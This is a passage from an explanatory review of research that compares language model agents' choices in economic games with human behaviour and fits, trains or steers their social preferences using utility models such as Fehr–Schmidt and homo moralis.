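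A distance also needs a baseline, because even two samples of people differ by chance. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) plots the distance between random samples of 1,000 human choices and the full human data, which shows how much of an agent's distance could be sampling error. Random play is a useful second baseline. Saxena and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to beat on the Wasserstein distance in classic games, partly because human choices are sometimes spread almost evenly across the options.

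### A score for ultimatum games

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, use a simpler measure, the deviation score. They instructed agents to be greedy, fair or selfless and set an expected share for each type. A fair proposer should keep 50% of the money, a greedy one at least 70%, and a selfless one at most 30%. The score is the gap between the expected share and the actual one:

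deviation = |expected share − agent's share|

The score is the deviation from an even split, in percentage points, so a fair proposer that keeps 90% scores 40 and one that keeps half scores 0. A low score is good for offers and acceptances. Rejections should have a high score because a fair responder has more reason to reject an offer of nothing, which scores 50, than an even split.

The score showed a gap between the agents' plans and their results. In 2,700 simulated games of up to five rounds, agents with greedy instructions chose a greedy opening strategy in 896 of 899 cases, but they settled for 60–64% of the money on average when they were the proposers.

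However, the deviation score has two weaknesses as a measure of human likeness. First, Yadav and colleagues took the expected shares from their reading of earlier research, not from a human sample. The meta-analysis described earlier found that real proposers offer about 40% on average, so a typical person playing the "fair" role would score 10 and look less human than a machine that always splits evenly. The score is therefore closer to a measure of norms than of behaviour. Second, it ignores direction, so a fair responder that refuses an offer of *all* the money gets the same top mark as one that refuses an offer of nothing.

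### The first comparisons

Mei and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023, with 88,595 people, mostly students, who had played the same games on a classroom platform. Each chatbot played each role 30 times. Averaged over the games, GPT-4's choice was more typical of people than a randomly chosen person's in 45.2% of pairings and less typical in 31.3%, with the rest tied. If both choices came from randomly chosen people, each would be the more typical one equally often, so by this test GPT-4's choices were more typical than a random person's. GPT-3.5's choice was more often the less typical one.

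GPT-4 did badly on the Turing test in the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperated in the first round 91.67% of the time, compared with 45.12% for people, and won just 3.8% of its pairings. An agent that always defected would have scored as the most human player possible, winning 45% of pairings and losing none, because slightly more than half of people defected.

In the other early study, a trust-game experiment, Xie and colleagues coined the term "behavioral alignment". They had GPT-4 play as 53 invented personas. It sent an average of $6.90 out of $10 when the receiver could return money, and $6.30 when the receiver could not. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity as people do. The effect is in the same direction as the one James Cox found in people, but only about a quarter of the size. Smaller models such as Llama 2 13B showed no such effect.

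Even so, their approach has an advantage over comparing averages, because an agent can match a human average by luck but is much less likely to change its behaviour by the right amount, for the right reason, when the rules change.

### Cooperation in 25 models

Affonso tested much newer models and found far larger differences between them. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a measure of trust ranged almost as widely, from 0.03 to 0.66. In games where players only have to coordinate, all 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85, so the models differ mostly in how they treat a partner whose interests conflict with their own.

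The table shows seven of the models. All figures are percentages. The last two columns give the model's cooperation rate immediately after its partner cooperated or defected.

| Model | All rounds | First round | Last round | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
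| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.8 | 1.0 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

These rates pool ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other group dilemmas. But one of the paper's figures labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates.

Affonso calls the developer the main predictor of how cooperative a model is, but the evidence for a developer effect is weaker than this suggests. Anthropic's six models have an average cooperation rate of about 60%, against 35% for Google's six and 30% for OpenAI's eight. However, OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%, and three of the seven developers have only one model in the sample. Calculated from the published rates, the developer accounts for about 40% of the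 variation between models, but sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for about 25% on average. The strongest evidence for a developer effect is that Anthropic's four larger models all fall between 69.0% and 71.5%.

Comparing large models with small ones is also risky, because they had different partners. The nine larger models met only fixed programs, once each. The 16 smaller ones also met each other, and many of those partners were uncooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time, but its partners had cooperated in the previous round only about half the time, while Opus 4.6's partners had done so 72% of the time. If Haiku had reacted to partners the same way but met cooperation as often as Opus, its rate would have been about 14 points higher, which is nearly half of the gap between them. Opus's own cooperation led to some of its partners'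 cooperation, since tit-for-tat cooperates with players who cooperate, but the published rates aren't enough to determine how much.

Comparisons between generations of small models are safer because those models had the same range of partners. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% in Gemini 3. Neither trend holds for the companies' larger models. Cooperation fell from 53.7% in GPT-4.1 to 23.0% in GPT-5.3 but rose to 48.4% in GPT-5.4, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 percentage points less than Gemini 3 Pro.

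Defection rises from about 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 94% with GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". The 33-fold figure is the fall in *cooperation* from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano. The practical warning still stands, because a procurement agent that went from cooperating half the time to almost never would be an unpleasant surprise for its suppliers. An evaluator should rerun the test whenever the underlying model changes.

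According to Affonso, 10–20% of people still cooperate in the final round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length, when partners can no longer retaliate. Three of the Claude models did so 56–59% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1% of ninth rounds but never in the tenth. The last-round rates that the paper gives for nine models average 23%, which is close to the human range, but none of the individual rates falls within that range.

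For the partner, this difference matters more than the overall rate. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 look like decent partners for nine rounds and then almost always defect. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but concedes that they may not reason backwards from the end of the game. Longer games, or games with an unknown end, would help separate the two explanations.

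### How much the human baseline matters

Affonso compares these models with a human cooperation rate of about 37%. That figure comes from one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, in which people have no future rounds with their partner to consider, whereas most of the models' games lasted ten rounds.

The number of models that count as more cooperative than people depends on the human baseline. In a 2022 experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, whose data Gao and Raffo use, people played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs in two conditions. They cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Of Affonso's 25 models, 14 are more cooperative than people against the 37% baseline, six against 56.1%, and 17 against 28.5%.

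Affonso's models played shorter games, with different payoffs and partners, so neither of those figures is the right baseline for them. The best baseline would come from people playing the same games against the same programs. These data shouldn't be very hard to collect, because the programs already exist. The last-round comparison is more reliable because the human figures come from games with a known number of rounds, although the models' figures still pool ten different games.

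Gao and Raffo ran five small open models through both conditions. People roughly halved their cooperation when partners changed. None of the models did anything similar:

- Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions.
- Gemma fell only from 93% to 88%, the largest drop of the five.
- Phi went the wrong way, from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing ones.

Phi's 28% with a fixed partner is almost exactly the human rate with changing partners, and its 50% with changing partners is close to the human rate with a fixed partner. An evaluator who mixed up the two human baselines would wrongly conclude that Phi behaves much like people.

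The experiment has limits beyond the fixed colour labels. In the changing-partner condition, the model played against an agent without a memory rather than a series of different players. The prompt also described the model as a human with limited ability to compute strategies, and then instructed it to choose only to maximise its points. Gao and Raffo report no significance tests, but the differences are large, and a model that cooperates every time under both sets of rules is clearly not responding to partners as people do.

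Whether a model matches people can also depend on when in a game the two are compared. Bin Tareaf tested 12 open models and counted a match only if the model's result fell within a set margin of the human one. In the first round of a public goods game, 8 of the 11 models with usable data matched people's contributions. By the end, when people's contributions have fallen, none did.

### Are models nicer than people?

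Many people have the impression that language models are nicer than humans. A University of Michigan news release about Mei and colleagues' study suggested that people could trust ChatGPT more for negotiation, dispute resolution or caregiving if they knew it was "more altruistic and cooperative than average humans".

That fairly describes the two models in the study, which both gave more than people did in the dictator game, invested more in the trust game and contributed more to the public good. It also fits most of Gao and Raffo's results, since four of their five models cooperated more than people did with a fixed partner, and all five did with changing partners.

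Whether a language model is nicer than people depends on the model and the game, and it can change with the next release. GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperate less than people do under any of the human baselines above. Bin Tareaf found that none of the 12 open models fell within the human range of 20–50% in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. That range comes from the same meta-study as Affonso's 37%, so it may not suit a repeated game perfectly.

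High cooperation rates are also weak evidence that an agent is nice. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates more than any other model in Affonso's sample, but only 4.5% of the time after a partner defects, which most people would probably call fair rather than nice. Qwen cooperated unconditionally in Gao and Raffo's experiment and earned 300 points, well above the human average of 212, but only because its partner always cooperated too. Against a partner who always defected, it would have earned nothing for its principal. Affonso found that Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22.2% of the time) than after its partner cooperated (14.3%), which gives partners a reason to defect.

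### One agent or a whole population

Language models have trouble reproducing how much people differ from each other. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) sorts earlier work into two themes: models look human in aggregate, and they become more deterministic as they become more capable. Newer models still have this problem. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. General-purpose language models predicted people's average behaviour better than models trained specifically on behavioural data, but they underestimated how much people vary.

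Much of BehaviorBench, however, tests how well models predict or imitate people, rather than how they choose when playing for themselves. A model could predict exactly how often people keep all the money and still always split it evenly in its own games, so an evaluator who wants to know how an agent will treat a partner has to let it make its own choices.

Evaluators can get more varied choices from a model by giving it different instructions. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* describes prompting a model to act as different types of player, for example more or less risk-averse ones, and then taking a weighted mix of their choices. The mixtures come much closer to human behaviour than the model's choices under the default prompt. Some of that improvement is expected, because the researchers chose the weights to minimise the distance to the human data.

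A newer alternative is the decision model, which reads a description of a situation and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Saxena and colleagues compared ten of these with eight language models in November 2026. On seven roles from the games in Mei and colleagues' data, they compared the four leading decision models with the language models in 80 pairings. In 79 of them, the decision model was significantly closer to the human distribution, measured by Wasserstein distance. On the Turing test, every language model beat all four decision models. The language models mostly picked the most common human choice, while the decision models spread their answers more like people do.

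They found the same thing with job choices. In a field experiment, applicants chose between a standard office job and an alternative, such as working from home, at different wages. As the pay for working from home increased, the share of people who chose it rose gradually. The decision models reproduced this curve quite well, but the language models switched to it almost all at once.

This doesn't make decision models better aligned in the sense that matters to a partner. A single person with settled preferences would also switch at one particular wage, and the smooth curve appears only when researchers combine many people's choices. Mei and colleagues noted of their own data that the human variation is between people, while a chatbot's variation comes from asking the same chatbot repeatedly. An agent that copied the human distribution in the dictator game by choosing at random in the right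 proportions would match people overall but leave about a third of recipients with nothing.

Variety in a model's choices matters most when researchers use models in place of human participants. It also matters when one model makes the same kind of decision on behalf of millions of people, because its habits replace the range of behaviour others would otherwise have met. For an agent that deals with one partner at a time, it is more useful to check whether its choices are within the normal human range and whether they change with the situation as people's choices do.

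## Estimating an agent's social preferences and training them

If an agent splits £10 evenly a hundred times, an evaluator knows how it plays the dictator game but not whether it will refuse a low offer or return a partner's cooperation. A utility function can help predict those choices. It gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent tends to choose. If one function explains an agent's choices in several games, an evaluator can estimate it from some of them and predict behaviour in games the agent hasn't played.

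### The Fehr–Schmidt model

The most common utility function for this purpose comes from a 1999 paper by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For two players, it is

U = own payoff − α · max(other's payoff − own payoff, 0) − β · max(own payoff − other's payoff, 0)

Here α (alpha) is how much a player minds having less than the other player, often called envy, and β (beta) is how much they mind having more, often called guilt. Both are zero for a selfish player.

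Take a responder in an ultimatum game who is offered s out of £10, where s is less than half. The proposer would keep 10 − s, so the responder would be behind by 10 − 2s. Accepting is worth s − α(10 − 2s) and refusing is worth 0. The responder therefore accepts if

s ≥ 10α / (1 + 2α)

With an α of 0.5, the lowest acceptable offer is £2.50. It approaches £5 as α grows, so envy alone never makes anyone refuse an even split.

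A dictator who gives away s of the 10 pounds, up to half, is ahead by 10 − 2s. The dictator's utility is 10 − s − β(10 − 2s), which changes by 2β − 1 with each extra pound given. The dictator therefore gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below 0.5. Nobody gives more than half, because that costs money and puts the dictator behind.

Suppose an evaluator has found an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.6 from these two games, and wants to predict play in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). Against a partner who cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2. Against a partner who defects, cooperating is worth 0 − 0.5 × 5 = −2.5 and defecting is worth 1. The evaluator should therefore predict that this player will cooperate with cooperators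 and defect against defectors.

The model also has clear limits. It can explain a dictator who gives £3 only if β is exactly 0.5, because at any other value the best choice is to give nothing or half. It can explain the Au and Gnau responders who turned down more than half only if β is above 1, which would mean they would throw away their own money just to be less far ahead.

Real choices also vary, so researchers add noise to the model. They usually assume that a player chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(U/λ), where a small λ (lambda) means little noise. For a dictator with a β of 0.6, the even split is worth 5 and keeping everything is worth 4. The dictator picks the even split 2.7 times as often as keeping everything if λ is 1, and about 22,000 times as often if λ is 0.1. Researchers then look for the values of α, β and λ that make the observed choices most probable.

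### Homo moralis

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a different kind of utility in 2013. Their *homo moralis* cares about its own payoff, but also about what that payoff would be if everyone acted the same way:

U = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

π(x, y) is the player's own payoff from strategy x when the partner plays y, and κ (kappa) is the weight on the "what if everyone did this" question, which the philosopher Immanuel Kant made famous. With a κ of 0, the player is selfish.

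In the same prisoner's dilemma, a player with a κ of 0.4 who expects the partner to defect gets 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from cooperating and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 from defecting. If the player expects the partner to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. This player therefore cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, the opposite of the Fehr–Schmidt player above, because defecting raises the player's own payoff by 2 against a cooperator but only by 1 against a defector. With a κ above 0.5 the player always cooperates, and with a κ below a third it always defects.

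*Homo moralis* isn't necessarily generous either. Suppose a coin toss decides who is the dictator. If everyone gave the same amount, each person would average £5 whatever that amount was. So the Kantian part of the utility is the same for every gift, and the selfish part is highest when the dictator keeps everything. People rating how appropriate different splits are would strongly disapprove of that choice, so an agent trained to be moral in this sense could still be psychologically misaligned.

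### Could any stable preference explain the choices?

Before fitting a utility function, an evaluator should check that the agent's choices are consistent enough for one to fit them. If an agent chooses a 5–5 split over 7–3, and then chooses 7–3 from a longer list that still includes 5–5, no fixed ranking can explain both choices unless the agent is indifferent between the two splits. Choices can also form longer loops, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that if a set of spending choices contains no such loops, some well-behaved utility function could have produced it.

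An agent can easily pass a consistency test by being rigid. If it always splits evenly, it will never contradict itself, whether it cares about equality or just repeats a familiar answer. More informative tests change a detail that should affect the agent's choice, or one that shouldn't, to see whether it responds appropriately.

In the Federal Reserve staff working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) estimated and trained the social preferences of ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the dictator game, most models offered close to half, and the size of the pot made practically no difference. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little.

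The wording of the game mattered much more. Cook and colleagues asked the models to advise the dictator, to play the dictator in a game described in the third person, or to play in a game described in the first person. The table shows the shares offered, calculated from their regression estimates.

| Model | Advises the dictator | Plays, third person | Plays, first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
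| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |

The difference between advising and playing may be reasonable, since an adviser owes some loyalty to the person it advises. The difference between the last two columns is harder to defend, because Mistral Small 3.1 has the same role and payoffs in both but offers almost three times as much when the prompt uses the third person.

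Cook and colleagues also rewrote the game as a currency trade, in which a trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount. The payoffs had the same structure, but offers moved sharply towards zero, and those from both Llama 4 models fell to exactly zero. The researchers take this as evidence that fairness in these models is fragile. But few people would think that a trader owes a financial institution half of a position, so the models may have applied a different norm to the trade. To test this, an evaluator would also need people's ratings for the trading version.

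Models may also confuse one game with another. Phi 4 justified offering 40% partly by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%. That is a reason to be generous in an ultimatum game, where both players get nothing if the offer is refused, but in this game the dictator kept the whole pot after a refusal. Phi 4 seems to have answered as if it were playing the ultimatum game, a famous experiment. Its offer would then reflect its training data more than how much weight it gives to the other player.

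Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt model to these offers and concluded that most of the AI models are more averse to inequality than people are. (They use α for guilt and β for envy, the reverse of the usual convention, and report logarithms. The figures here are converted.) For eight of the nine AI models they could fit, β was between about 1.5 and 3.7, while the figures they cite for people are between 0.4 and 0.5 for both parameters.

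The dictator game can't support such a precise comparison. A dictator with a β of 0.6 and one with a β of 3 both split evenly, so the estimate depends on how often the model strays from half, which also depends on the noise. For Phi 4, the published estimates are equivalent to a β of 1.48, an α of 1.82 and a λ of 0.31, but a β of 0.81, an α of 0.24 and a λ of 0.1 would predict exactly the same distribution of offers. The data do show that β is above 0.5 for models that cluster around the even split. To find out how far above, researchers would need a game in which giving has a different price, for example one where the other player receives only 50p for each pound given.

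**A harder consistency test.** Cook and colleagues also had models look for a job. In each period, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and a wage offer, and can either take the job for good or wait for a better offer. There is a small chance of dying in each period. This measures patience rather than a social preference, but it tests consistency more thoroughly because the right answer changes with the numbers. The researchers checked three things:

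1. Does the model refuse wages below the benefit?
2. Is there a threshold wage above which it mostly accepts and below which it mostly refuses?
3. Does any level of patience make that threshold optimal?

Nearly all the models accepted some wages below the benefit. Gemma 3, one of the larger models in this test, had a clear threshold almost every time, while the smallest model, Mistral 7B, accepted nearly everything. Many clear thresholds made no economic sense. Some level of patience could explain 874 of Gemma 3's 1,080 thresholds, but only 273 of the 618 from Phi 4 Reasoning Plus. The estimated patience also varied widely for the same model and wording, and it changed when the problem was about selling an asset instead of finding a job. So a model can look perfectly consistent when it divides a pot and still have no stable preference in a more complicated problem.

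### Training an agent to follow a utility function

Estimation infers a utility function from an agent's behaviour. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) instead chose a utility function, worked out how someone with that utility would play, and trained GPT-4o on the answers.

They first tested GPT-4o without any extra training. It played a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move, and trust and ultimatum games simplified to two options at each step. Each game had six sets of payoffs, and the model went through all of them 50 times. The human data came from 112 people who had faced the same payoffs in an earlier experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Alger.

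GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did. It also seemed to pay little attention to the stakes: people returned a partner's cooperation between 15% and 50% of the time depending on the payoffs, and GPT-4o did so at least 90% of the time with all six sets. Its beliefs didn't match its behaviour either. It returned cooperation 98% of the time but expected only 67% of others to do so, whereas people's expectations were close to their own behaviour. (Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, did the opposite and almost never cooperated.)

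Lu and colleagues made 400 training examples for each of two agents, one purely self-interested and the other a *homo moralis* with a κ of 0.5. Each example was a sequential prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs, followed by worked reasoning and the optimal strategy. The calculations assumed that other players cooperate as often as the people in the human data: 33% of the time when moving first, 28% when responding to cooperation and 11% when responding to defection.

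In one example, both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 90 while the cooperator gets 34. A self-interested player who moves second always defects, because it gets 90 instead of 81 if the first player cooperated and 38 instead of 34 if the first player defected. When it moves first, it can expect an average of 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting, where 0.28 and 0.11 are the chances that the second player cooperates after each move. So the model learns to cooperate when it moves first and to defect when it moves second. *Homo moralis* would also return cooperation when it moves second. It gets 9 points less by doing so, but if everyone did it, players would average 81 instead of 62.

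In four-fifths of the examples, the target utility led to a different strategy than alternatives such as altruism or envy would. This helps the model learn the intended preference rather than a similar one.

**Results in the games.** The table shows the percentage of times each kind of player took each action, averaged over the six sets of payoffs.

| Action | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Kantian agent |
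|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prisoner's dilemma* | | | | |
| Cooperates when moving first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Returns cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Cooperates after defection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| *Trust game* | | | | |
| Invests | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Returns money | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| *Ultimatum game* | | | | |
| Offers an even split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Accepts an uneven split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

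The training clearly worked in one respect. The self-interested agent never cooperated as the second player in the prisoner's dilemma, while the Kantian agent usually returned cooperation. The Kantian agent's responses to the payoffs also fit its utility function. It always returned cooperation with five of the six sets of payoffs, but did so only 32% of the time with the sixth, in which the players earned more in total when one exploited the other than when both cooperated.

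Results from games outside the training set suggest that neither agent reliably follows the preferences it was trained on, although Lu and colleagues describe both as largely consistent with them. A self-interested player would never return money in the trust game, just as it would never return cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but the self-interested agent returned money 55% of the time. In the most uneven ultimatum game, the responder could accept 15 points or refuse and get 10. The self-interested agent refused in all 50 sessions. The Kantian agent refused 98% of the time, although its utility gives it no reason to refuse either. Untrained GPT-4o accepted that offer 54% of the time and people 81%, so the training made both agents worse at following their supposed preferences.

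The self-interested agent also made mistakes in the training game, where it cooperated as first mover with every set of payoffs. With one set, its own stated beliefs implied that cooperating was worth about 28 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many cases in which cooperating first was the right answer. The answer format may also have hurt performance. They trained the agents to work through the sums, but the original test limited answers to 20 characters. If the trained agents faced the same limit, they had no room to write out their calculations.

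They then fitted one utility function with envy, guilt and a Kantian term to the choices of each agent:

| Player | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Kantian weight (κ) | Noise (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 1.77 |
| Self-interested agent | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 4.53 |
| Kantian agent | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 2.41 |

The Kantian agent's κ of 0.41 is reasonably close to the 0.5 used in training, but its guilt estimate should have been zero. The self-interested agent should have had zero for α, β and κ. Its guilt fell substantially, but its κ rose above that of untrained GPT-4o. Lu and colleagues point out that κ is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to act as it does, because the selfish and Kantian parts of the utility then have the same value.

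**Results in moral dilemmas.** Lu and colleagues next tested the agents with questions about self-driving cars from a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues. All three versions of GPT-4o said every time that a car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. About three-quarters of people agreed. The two trained agents differed most clearly when asked how likely they were to buy such a car, on a scale from 0 to 100. The self-interested agent averaged 20 with a family member on board and 87.5 with a coworker. The Kantian agent gave about 66 in both cases.

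Lu and colleagues interpret the self-interested agent's answers as a response to personal stakes and the Kantian agent's as impartiality. The agent was a passenger in both scenarios, though, so a purely self-interested buyer would want the car that protects its passengers either way. But the self-interested agent's average interest in that car was 0 with a family member on board and about 1 with a coworker. The Kantian agent's answers are close to those of untrained GPT-4o (66 and 71), so most of its apparent impartiality was there before training.

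**Results in pricing.** Finally, pairs of agents ran competing firms for 300 rounds. Each firm would charge 1.47 if they competed in a single round and 1.93 if they acted as a monopoly. When the agents were told to protect long-run profit, untrained GPT-4o charged 1.84 on average at the end, the self-interested agents 1.73 and the Kantian agents 1.64. With a prompt pointing out that undercutting a rival increases sales, they charged 1.53, 1.48 and 1.44.

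The Kantian agents' low prices would be best for customers, but they don't follow from the Kantian utility. That utility gives weight to the profit a firm would earn if both firms charged its price, and this profit is highest at the monopoly price. With the experiment's demand function and a κ of 0.5, two *homo moralis* firms would charge about 1.71 in a single round, well above the competitive price. The Kantian agents should therefore have charged *more* than the self-interested ones. The training prompts may have taught them a general idea of moral behaviour, or the difference may be noise, since each average comes from only three runs.

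Lu and colleagues show that 400 examples from one game can change a model's behaviour in many other situations, but their results don't show that the model acquired the utility function behind those examples.

### Telling an agent how to behave

Putting the desired preference in the prompt takes far fewer resources than training. Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, wrote 15 role descriptions for GPT-3.5, such as "a selfless philanthropist" or "a ruthless equities trader", and varied other details of the prompt to create 450 simulated participants. The roles worked well in the dictator game, where altruistic roles had an average cooperation score of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for selfish roles and 0.03 for competitive ones.

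The differences were much smaller in a six-round prisoner's dilemma, where altruistic roles cooperated 67% of the time and selfish ones 41%. Roles described as cooperative responded to their partners to some extent, but they cooperated no less with a partner who always defected than with one who defected once and then copied their moves, contrary to what Phelps and Russell had expected. The newest version of GPT-3.5 they tested kept cooperating at a high rate in altruistic roles whatever the partner did, unlike earlier versions.

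Newer models can follow some assigned preferences almost perfectly. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) told four models, including GPT-4o, that they cared only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about their own payoff. The models then chose between two ways of dividing money and nearly always picked the option that matched the instruction.

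Lu and colleagues also tried prompting GPT-4o, describing it either as self-interested or as balancing self-interest with Kantian concerns. With both prompts, it cooperated often and responded little to payoffs. The results probably differ from those of the Horton experiment because the sequential games required more reasoning. The model had to predict what the other player would do and then calculate the value of each strategy, whereas in the Horton experiment it could find the right answer by comparing a few numbers.

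Vague descriptions work even less well. Cook and colleagues gave models fictional biographies that included an occupation, an education and a home town. These explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers in the dictator game, but less than 6% for each of the other models. Given the biography of an experienced accountant, for instance, Mistral Small 3.1 still offered 45% and justified the offer in accounting terms.

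### Learning norms from people

Some expectations are hard to write down as a weight on someone else's payoff. When a driver and a pedestrian reach a crossing at the same time, both usually know who will go first, though neither may be able to explain why. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, turned this situation into a simple computer game. Players lost points for changing speed, the first to cross earned 50, and in a collision the driver lost 100 and the pedestrian 150. The researchers recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 people and compared those that went well with those that didn't.

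Three things distinguished the successful encounters:

- **Predictability.** It became clear early on who would go first. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is high when several outcomes are about equally likely.
- **Complementary priorities.** One player pushed ahead while the other gave way. The researchers expressed each player's concern for the other as an angle, from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. In good encounters, the two angles soon added up to about 90°.
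- **Recognition of advantage.** The player with the better starting position or speed usually went first.

Yang and colleagues put these three principles into the prompts of five language models. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the researchers trained small, fast programs to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had these programs play with people. The combined score of human and program was nearly four times as high with the principles as with a plain description of the task, and 43% higher than when two people played together. The human partners also scored better with this program than with any other.

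Much of the improvement over human pairs may come from caution, because collisions lower the score so much. With the three principles, the score was only 12% higher than with a prompt that told the model to put avoiding collisions first, which implies that the cautious program was already about 28% better than two people. The principles still helped, since extreme caution usually means letting the other player go first.

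When the programs played each other, those that only imitated human play did worse than the one with explicit principles. The program trained only on the best human encounters did worse than those trained on a mixture, probably because its training data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start. These results support the distinction between behaving as people do and behaving so that people can cooperate in return.

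A norm learned this way can also reproduce an unfair arrangement. Even when drivers and pedestrians in the experiment started from equal positions, drivers tended to go first, and pedestrians had more to lose in a collision. An agent that learns to respect this "advantage" learns that the more vulnerable party should give way.

### Looking for altruism inside a model

Researchers can also look inside the model for what produces generous choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They had Llama 3.1 8B play the dictator game with two prompts that differed in a single word. The model gave 49.1% on average when prompted as a "generous" decision-maker, 22.1% as a "selfish" one, and 46.4%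 with neither word.

They picked out the 2,048 features that differed most between the two prompts, then copied the values of some of these features from one condition into the other. A group of 328 features that are relatively more active when the model solves multi-step reasoning problems had the most influence. Setting these to their "selfish" values while the model read the "generous" prompt reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with features linked to quick judgements reduced it by only 1 point.

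The researchers then combined the differences into a single adjustment that they could apply to any prompt. It also made the model more or less generous in ultimatum and public goods games. In the trust game, adjusting the model in the generous direction raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, and adjusting it in the selfish direction lowered the average to 2.8%. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment doesn't just raise or lower every number the model gives.

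This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same internal mechanisms in different games, which its choices alone could not show. It is weaker evidence about why the model is normally generous. Zhang and colleagues found the features by comparing the words "generous" and "selfish", so adjusting them may work much like adding one of those words to the prompt. A model could respond strongly to the word "selfish" internally without using the same features when nobody mentions selfishness. The researchers could test this by switching the features off under a neutral prompt, rather than pushing them in one direction, and seeing whether the generosity disappears.

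Cook and colleagues steered models in a similar way, using an adjustment built from prompts about currency trading. This adjustment changed offers in the dictator game for all four models whose results they show, but the equivalent adjustments for patience and risk worked inconsistently in the job search.

### Does a fitted utility predict anything new?

The main objection to all these estimates is that a utility function may only summarise how a model responds to one style of prompt. With enough parameters, a utility function can fit almost any set of choices. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the Fehr–Schmidt model is flexible enough to explain essentially anything in their dictator game. Lu and colleagues describe their estimates as a compact summary of behaviour, without direct psychological meaning.

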